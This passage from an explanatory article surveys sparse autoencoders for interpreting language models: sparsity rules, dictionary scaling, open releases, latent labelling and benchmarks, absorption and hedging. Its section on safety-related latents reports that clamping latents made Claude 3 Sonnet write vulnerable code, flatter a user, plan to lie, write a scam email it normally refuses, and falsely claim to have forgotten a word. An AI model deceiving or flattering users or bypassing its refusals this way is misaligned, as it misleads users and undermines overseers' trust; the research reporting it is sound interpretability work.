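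The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a rare surname. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) addresses this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.

The table applies both rules to a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$. For simplicity, the five decoder vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and all the readings together reconstruct each activation exactly. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the readings that the rule drops.

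| | Simple token | Complex token |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 4, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 3, 0, 2, 1.5 |
| TopK keeps | 4, 0.3 | 3, 2 |
| Squared error with TopK | 0.04 | 2.41 |
| BatchTopK keeps | 4 | 3, 2, 1.5 |
| Squared error with BatchTopK | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Both rules use four latents in total, but TopK keeps a reading of 0.3 from one token and drops a reading of 1.5 from the complex token. Keeping the 1.5 instead of the 0.3 cuts the total error from 2.45 to 0.29.

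But a token's code now depends on the rest of its batch. If the complex token had shared its batch with a token whose readings were 3.5, 2.5 and 2.2, it would have kept only its reading of 3. This would be strange in an interpretability tool, so after training BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold equal to the smallest reading kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the table, the smallest reading kept is 1.5. If the average were 1.4, the two tokens would keep the same latents as before, whatever else was in the batch. A token with no reading above 1.4 would keep no latents.

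The result is a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for the whole dictionary instead of one per latent. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every $k$ tested. It also reconstructed better than JumpReLU, but when Bussmann and his co-authors put the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$.

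*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes from such results that these rules can't be ranked by reconstruction alone. It also describes newer rules, such as AdaptiveK, which sets the number of latents for each input from a learned estimate of the input's complexity. None has become standard. Of the large collections released since 2025, one uses JumpReLU and another uses plain TopK.

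### Training on the model's output

All of these methods minimise the squared error, but errors of the same size can affect the model's predictions very differently. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by putting the reconstruction into the model during training and penalising the change in its predictions.

McDougall and colleagues used a version of it to fine-tune a few dictionaries that they had already trained in the ordinary way. Their loss was

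$$L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p, \hat{p})}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}(p, \hat{p})}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error, $p$ is the model's prediction with the original activation and $\hat{p}$ is its prediction with the reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match. (A tiny constant added to the denominator of $\alpha$ prevents division by zero.)

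Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so with $\beta = 1$, a 1% fall in the KL divergence counts as much as a 1% fall in the reconstruction error, however different their sizes. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the KL divergence, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

Keeping the reconstruction error in the loss matters because later layers might turn quite different activations into the same prediction. A dictionary trained only on predictions could therefore describe an activation that the model never computed. Training on predictions also takes a lot of compute, since each step has to run the rest of the language model and pass gradients back through it, which is a good reason to use it only for a short final stage.

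### Choosing L0

A larger L0 almost always improves the reconstruction, so we can't choose L0 by reconstruction error alone. But an L0 that is too small can produce the wrong latents. For example, suppose an activation has two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. They occur together 80% of the time, and each occurs alone 10% of the time. A TopK dictionary has two latents and can use only one per token.

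If the latents match the features, the dictionary must drop one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.8. If instead one latent points halfway between the two features and the other matches the first, the dictionary exactly reconstructs both the pair and the first feature alone. Its squared error is 0.5 when the second feature occurs alone, so its average error is only 0.05. Training will favor this second dictionary, even though neither latent matches the second feature.

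With $k = 2$ the problem disappears, because only the latents that match the features can reconstruct every case exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used the term "sparse but wrong" for dictionaries made inaccurate by a badly chosen L0.

If $k$ is too large, simple tokens must activate latents that have little to do with them. In one synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features at $k = 20$ but 23.4% at $k = 50$.

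On GPT-2 Small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained simple classifiers on single latents for 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language, and recorded the best latent for each task. As $k$ increased, scores rose and then fell. At $k = 512$, not far below the activation's 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured another cost of a large $k$. They took latents that were active on a text and checked how often each was still active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 with every combination of three sizes and three values of $k$. For rare latents, which they defined as active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, the results were:

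| $k$ | Chance that a rare latent stays active | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff (largest dictionary) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Reconstruction improved over the same range, and the size of the dictionary made little difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to crowding at the cutoff, where many latents have nearly equal readings and a small change in wording can reorder them. For example, one rare latent ranked 128th on the original text, the last place kept, and 155th on the paraphrase. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

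These numbers probably make large budgets look worse than they are. With $k = 128$, the test includes many weak activations that would be zero with $k = 32$, and weak activations are less stable. A latent that detects a particular word *should* switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. The test also represented each text by the average of its token activations, although the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct single-token activations.

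Still, the result is a reason not to read much into a latent that is barely above the cutoff. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem in GPT-2 by adding a training loss meant to keep the latents that are active on a text above the cutoff on its paraphrases. On held-out texts, the chance that a rare latent stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The same loss did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

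No accepted formula gives the right L0, so researchers usually train dictionaries at several values and compare them on the intended task. An analysis that depends on a particular latent is more convincing if a similar latent appears at a different L0.

### How large a dictionary, and at what cost

In 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$. Its largest dictionary had 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. With $k = 32$, the formula fitted to the GPT-4 dictionaries reduces to

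$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

With 131,072 latents this gives an FVU of 0.42, and with 16.8 million, 128 times as many, it gives 0.30. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers these figures to 0.34 and 0.23. For the smaller dictionary, quadrupling the number of active latents reduces FVU by about two thirds as much as making the dictionary 128 times larger, but it also leaves more active latents to interpret for each token.

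Training with the extra latents takes much more compute. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so 128 times as many latents need about 23 times as many tokens. If the compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, the total compute rises about 3,000-fold. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed $k$.

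The constant 0.20 means that, according to the fit, no number of latents would capture the last fifth of the variation at $k = 32$. The study suggests that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a sparse sum of directions can't capture efficiently. The fit can't hold for every dictionary size, because an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct it with zero error, though this would explain nothing about the activations.

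Even the largest dictionary failed to capture a lot of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary still scored 98.2% on loss recovered, which shows that a high score on this measure can hide a large drop in performance.

Dead latents are another obstacle at this scale. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in the study's tests died, meaning that they had not fired in 10 million tokens. The study used two remedies. It started each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, and it added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on what the live ones miss:

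$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha_{aux} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the error $e$ that uses only the dead latents with the largest readings. The auxiliary loss gives these latents a gradient, which the main loss can't do. Once a dead latent has learned a useful direction, its reading can grow large enough for the latent to enter the ordinary code. Unlike resampling, this method works continuously. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7% of latents were dead.

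Most of the study's other quality measures also improved with size, but larger dictionaries aren't always better. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than dictionaries with 16,000 at the same L0.

### Open collections

Few researchers have the compute to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so many rely on collections that others have released. The first large collection was Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024. Llama Scope, released later that year, covers a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

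Gemma Scope 2 is the broadest of these releases. It covers the pretrained and chat-tuned versions of each Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders for every layer, crosscoders that each span four layers, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. McDougall and colleagues trained its autoencoders with the Matryoshka method, which makes the first part of a dictionary usable on its own.

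In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, which covers only the residual stream of seven models, three from the Qwen3 series and four from the newer Qwen3.5. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. All but one are base versions without chat tuning. He et al. filled part of this gap in June 2026 with dictionaries for chat-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. When their paper appeared, they had only promised to release the weights in the following months.

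| Collection | Models | Where the autoencoders read | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 16,000 and up | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, target L0 from 10 to 150 |
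| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, $k$ of 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs (only some residual layers for 8B) | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU, L0 of 80 or 160 |

A model's dictionaries can together have more parameters than the model itself. For Qwen3.5-27B, each layer's dictionary has about 82,000 latents, and each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 5,120 dimensions, the same as the activation. That comes to about 840 million parameters per layer, or 54 billion for all 64 layers, twice as many as the model has.

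All of these collections cover models with public weights, and most cover models much smaller than the strongest ones. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, the largest supplier, wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, even as it released the new collection for others to use.

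## How a latent is labelled, tested and scored

Training gives each latent a number and two vectors, but not a label. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect text that activates it, describe what the examples have in common, and check whether the description holds for new text. They can also change the latent's value and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the description.

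### Writing a description

Researchers first run the language model and the encoder on a large body of text, recording where each latent fires and how strongly. They keep the strongest examples for each latent, usually with some weaker ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues divided the range between zero and a latent's maximum into equal steps and drew random examples from each step. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues combined the strongest examples with a random draw that favoured higher activations.

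A person or a language model then reads the examples, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. Dictionaries are now so large that language models do nearly all of this work. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) collected the 16 strongest examples for each of 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small open model, and had GPT-5 mini describe them. Some descriptions are clear, such as one for keyboard shortcuts, but others are hard to use. At least five latents received nearly the same description, about decorative symbols that mark menus and list items, and another description combined single letters, fragments of nouns and verbs, and pieces of contractions. Rough labels may be good enough here, because the purpose was to build a map for browsing the dictionary.

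### Predicting activations from the description

A description written from examples will fit those examples, so it needs testing on text that its writer hasn't seen. A latent described as "the Golden Gate Bridge" might fire on "Gate" and "Bridge" in the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937".

In a simulation test, a language model is given only the description and the sentence, and predicts the latent's activation on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Both 2023 studies scored their latents this way.

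Detection is a simpler test, in which a language model judge reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out the ones that should activate the latent. A description can score well even if it gets the topic right but the tokens wrong. Fuzzing addresses this by marking tokens in each passage and having the judge decide whether the marks fit the description. The marked tokens are sometimes the ones on which the latent fires and sometimes others, such as "opened" and "1937".

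A sort test doesn't use a description. The judge sees examples for two latents, then a new passage, and decides which latent the passage belongs to. This is easy if each latent's examples share a property and the two latents differ, even if the shared property is hard to put into words.

Karvonen and colleagues used detection, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each latent, the judge saw 14 passages in random order: two with the strongest activations, two drawn at random with higher activations favoured, and ten chosen at random from the rest of the text. The score was the fraction of passages it classified correctly. Since ten of the 14 passages should be inactive, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents and got an average of 0.84, a bit less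 than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score. The test samples only live latents, so a dictionary can score well even if most of its latents are dead.

### Precision and sensitivity

A latent's strongest examples make it look simpler than it is. If it fires on 10,000 tokens in a body of text, the top 20 are only 0.2% of its activations, and these are the most likely to fit a simple description. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, for instance, fired mostly on non-Arabic text when it was weakly active, and someone who looked only at the top examples would miss this.

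Two numbers describe how well a latent matches a concept:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{tokens with the concept on which the latent fires}}{\text{all tokens on which the latent fires}}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{tokens with the concept on which the latent fires}}{\text{all tokens with the concept}}$$

Suppose a text contains 1,000 tokens that refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent fires on 500 tokens, and 450 of these refer to the bridge. Its precision is 90% (450 of 500) and its sensitivity is 45% (450 of 1,000). If we count only the 200 tokens on which it fires most strongly, and all of them refer to the bridge, precision rises to 100% but sensitivity falls to 20%.

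Reading a latent's activating examples lets us measure only precision, because the 550 references it missed are not among them. To measure sensitivity, we need examples of the concept chosen without looking at the latent. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to do rigorously, because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept, especially an abstract one. A latent may also stand for something narrower than its description, in which case the misses are a fault of the description. In other cases, a more specific latent fires in its place, a problem called absorption.

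Random passages rarely expose these errors. If someone labels the Golden Gate latent "bridges", the judge will answer almost every question correctly, because the active passages all mention a bridge and few random passages do. A passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would reveal the mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count correct predictions on unseen text as only moderate evidence for a description. They see stronger evidence in tests on deliberately difficult counterexamples and on text that activates similar latents.

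### Ablation and clamping

Even an accurate description of a latent doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers also intervene on the latent. They ablate it by setting its value to zero, or clamp it by fixing it at some other value, often a very high one.

Giving the model the edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. The usual solution is to compute the error and add it back. If $e$ is the part of the activation $x$ that the autoencoder misses, then

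$$x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + e$$

Changing the code from $z$ to $z'$ while keeping $e$ gives

$$x' = W_{dec}\,z' + b_{dec} + e = x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

If only latent $i$ changes, from $z_i$ to a chosen value $c$, this becomes

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. The edit moves the activation along this one direction and changes nothing else. Ablation is the case $c = 0$.

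In the earlier worked example, the activation was $(3, 1.4)$ and the reconstruction was $(2.5, 1)$, so the error is $(0.5, 0.4)$. The active latent was 1.5, with decoder vector $(1, 0)$. Clamping the latent to 5 gives $(3, 1.4) + 3.5 \times (1, 0) = (6.5, 1.4)$, and ablating it gives $(1.5, 1.4)$. Without the error term, the activation would change to $(2.5, 1)$ even if the latent stayed at 1.5.

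Ablating every latent in turn is slow, because each one needs its own run of the model. Attribution estimates all the effects at once. Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens. Then

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

estimates how much that difference would fall if latent $i$ were set to zero. It is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when a large edit changes how later layers respond.

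If clamping a latent for sadness makes the model write sad text, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it that way. A small case illustrates a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for happy text and −1 for sad text, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would make the output happier if it were positive. A latent that reads and writes along $(0.71, 0.71)$ fires only on happy text, and clamping it to a high value makes the output happier. Ablating it on happy text also has an effect, because this changes the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$. The latent passes every test so far, even though the first coordinate never affects the output without these edits.

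Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses, if another part of the network carries the same information. Experimenters can reduce both risks by using values that the latent takes on real text, comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in another direction, and checking whether unrelated behaviour changes.

### Scaling Monosemanticity

Templeton and colleagues applied these tests to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Earlier dictionaries had mostly been trained on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model in everyday use. Using an L1 penalty, they trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model.

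| Latents | Dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By the same definition, OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 had more live latents than Anthropic's largest dictionary, which was twice the size, because so few of its latents were dead. In all three Anthropic dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

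The best-known latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check its precision, the team sampled about 1,000 of its activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each text fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). Almost all the strong activations occurred on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, which might mean the latent also represents related ideas, or that the dictionary had not separated them properly.

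As a basic check of sensitivity, the team ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the latent had a higher average activation than any other. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting effects usually required values beyond any seen in the data. The researchers suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, when several related latents would normally fire together. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. These experiments therefore show what a latent's direction can do at unusually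 high values, and are weaker evidence about its ordinary role.

The team had chosen the Golden Gate latent because its meaning was easy to check. For a fairer comparison, they also took 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and had Claude 3 Opus describe each one and predict its activations on unseen text. On average, the predictions were better for the latents. Of the latents sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, which suggests that the latents were not simply copies of neurons.

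A latent for errors in code shows how counterexamples can refine a description. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, so it might have detected Python errors or typos. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, which involves no typo. It did not fire on a typo in ordinary English. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

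Ablation helped find the latents that mattered for a particular answer. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. The five latents whose ablation weakened this answer most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Across the two prompts the team analysed in detail, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the effect of ablation, while activation had a correlation of only 0.12. The team called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same method found no interesting intermediate steps.

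Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own, so the reconstruction may still preserve it. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current methods would take more compute than it took to train the model.

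### Latents related to safety

The study attracted particular attention for latents that concern deception, bias, dangerous knowledge and other possible sources of harm. The team clamped several of them to multiples of their maximum activation:

| Latent | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | 5 times | Wrote C code with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
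| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Inner conflict | 2 times | Admitted that it could not forget a word, after being told to forget it |

The team found the last example, a latent for inner conflict, by looking at which latents were active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten the word. They had not expected to find it. This is an advantage of a dictionary, since a probe for deception would have required them to decide beforehand what to look for.

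Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these results. A model trained on a large part the internet will have learned about lies, so a latent for lying is no surprise and doesn't mean that the model lies. Latents for dangerous AI and for ghosts fired when users asked the model about itself, but this doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. A latent for harmful AI might fire because the model is explaining that it is meant to be harmless. They argued that it is more useful to ask when such latents fire. They also said that their work did not show any latent to be useful for safety. In later comparisons, simpler ways to steer a model have often done better than latents.

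### SAEBench

Selected examples can't tell us which of two dictionaries is better. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a stand-in for quality, while admitting that they had no principled way to choose the balance between error and sparsity. Most papers on new designs have likewise reported reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether improvements on that measure carry over to the things people want from a dictionary. It has eight metrics:

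| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How accurately a judge detects active passages from a latent's description |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that sees only one or a few latents recognises a known concept, such as a profession or a language |
| Absorption | How much of a simple property, a word's first letter, is carried by latents other than the main ones for that letter |
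| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about something and leave others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether clamping latents to negative values removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others |

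The RAVEL test, for example, copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the latents separate the facts cleanly, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

SCR starts with a classifier trained to identify people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender are correlated in its training data, so it learns to rely on both. The test ablates the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions. If gender information is spread over hundreds of latents, ablating 20 of them will not help much.

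Better reconstruction does not reliably mean better scores on practical tasks. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained every design on the same data in the same order. In the largest Gemma dictionaries, with L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka autoencoders came fifth. But at typical levels of sparsity, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The standard ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, yet with more than 200 active latents it beat all the others at sparse probing with a single latent.

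Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents, but in most designs they also had worse absorption and lower SCR scores. Matryoshka's SCR scores, however, generally improved with size. All dictionaries received the same number of training tokens, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained.

The best L0 also depended on the task. Lower values often made latents easier to interpret, but scores on TPP and RAVEL were better above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. They did not combine the metrics into an overall score, because any weighting would have been arbitrary.

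Some of the metrics are poor measures of quality. Chanin found in 2026 that SCR and TPP can fall as an autoencoder trains, and recommended against using either. Matryoshka autoencoders still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, which shows that a ranking by reconstruction can differ from a ranking by other useful properties.

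## How dictionaries split, merge and miss features

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents. This objective does not directly reward latents that match the model's features, and mismatched latents sometimes score better. Most of the failures below arise this way, so better optimisation alone would not remove them.

### Splitting and composition

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, some latents divided into several narrower ones, an effect they called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

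Splitting reduces the number of active latents. Suppose a model represents punctuation along one direction and commas, full stops and question marks along others. A large dictionary can give each mark its own latent, with a decoder vector that includes the punctuation direction. A comma then activates one latent instead of two. But as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

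Composition reduces the number of active latents in the same way when the properties are independent. Six latents can describe three colours and three shapes, but a blue square activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that colour and shape vary separately.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Both are easy to find, and for some purposes two latents are more useful than one.

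### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. A linear probe can still detect the initial S from the same activation, and the model can spell the word.

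Chanin and colleagues tested whether latent 1085 carried the missing information. They gave the model prompts such as "mirth has the first letter: M" and measured how much higher it scored the right letter than other letters. For "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the probe's S direction from latent 1085's decoder vector before ablating it. The S direction is only a small part of that vector, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 would, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

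To see why training favours this, let the S direction be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "short" be $(0, 1)$. The activation is $(1, 0)$ for "sun" and $(1, 1)$ for "short". All decoder vectors have length 1.

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code for "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Code for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
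| L1 norm for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. In the second, the S latent has the encoder vector $(1, -1)$, which gives a reading of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

*A is for Absorption* proves a version of this in which a number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the expected L1 norm is

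$$p_{both}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{parent}$$

where $p_{both}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{parent}$ the probability that only the general one is. Any increase in $\delta$ lowers the cost. (The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder vectors, so the cost for "short" falls from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41.) Rules that limit the number of latents also reward absorption, because it frees a latent for something else. Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

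The saving depends on a hierarchy where the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In a toy test with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 if both features were present at full strength, and stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

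Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption appeared as they enlarged dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

Absorption is therefore a serious problem when a latent is used as a detector. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent. The misses occur systematically, on special cases common enough to have their own latents. Changing L0 didn't solve the problem in the first-letter tests. Latents in sparser dictionaries were precise but missed many tokens, those in denser dictionaries missed fewer but gave more false alarms, and none matched the linear probe.

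The measured rates are probably too low. The test counts a case only if the main latents are completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the information about the first letter to later tokens.

### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but it leaves more features without a latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the smaller dictionary's latents then mix in parts of correlated features. This resembles the earlier example in which L0 was too small, except that here the dictionary has too few latents.

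One of their toy cases has two features at right angles and only one latent. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs, the two occur together on 10%, and the second never occurs alone. The latent uses the same unit vector to encode and decode.

- If the vector is $(1, 0)$, it matches the first feature. The squared error is 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
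- If the vector is $(0.96, 0.29)$, tilted 17 degrees towards the second feature, the errors are 0.08 and 0.45. The average is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07.

The tilted latent has a lower loss because squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it is tilted. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the second. When both features can occur alone and are only weakly correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty does prevent hedging.

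*Feature Hedging* looked for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 latents to dictionaries already trained on Gemma 2 2B, then training them further. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder vector should move once a new latent takes over the extra feature. The study measured how far the old vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with a copy that received the same training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The remaining movement was much higher for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size.

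Random directions may be too easy a baseline, because learned directions are concentrated where activations vary most, and the effects of ordinary training noise could be concentrated there as well. The trend with dictionary size is more convincing than the claim that no dictionary is free of hedging. Together with the results on absorption, this trend means that changing a dictionary's size can reduce either hedging or absorption while making the other worse.

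### The search for canonical units

After early work, researchers could still hope that a large enough dictionary would find the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They ran two experiments to test whether latents are complete and atomic.

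The first, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The researchers trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in the larger dictionary of a pair, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one. Adding a latent with a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, so they called such latents novel. Adding a more similar latent usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. These latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

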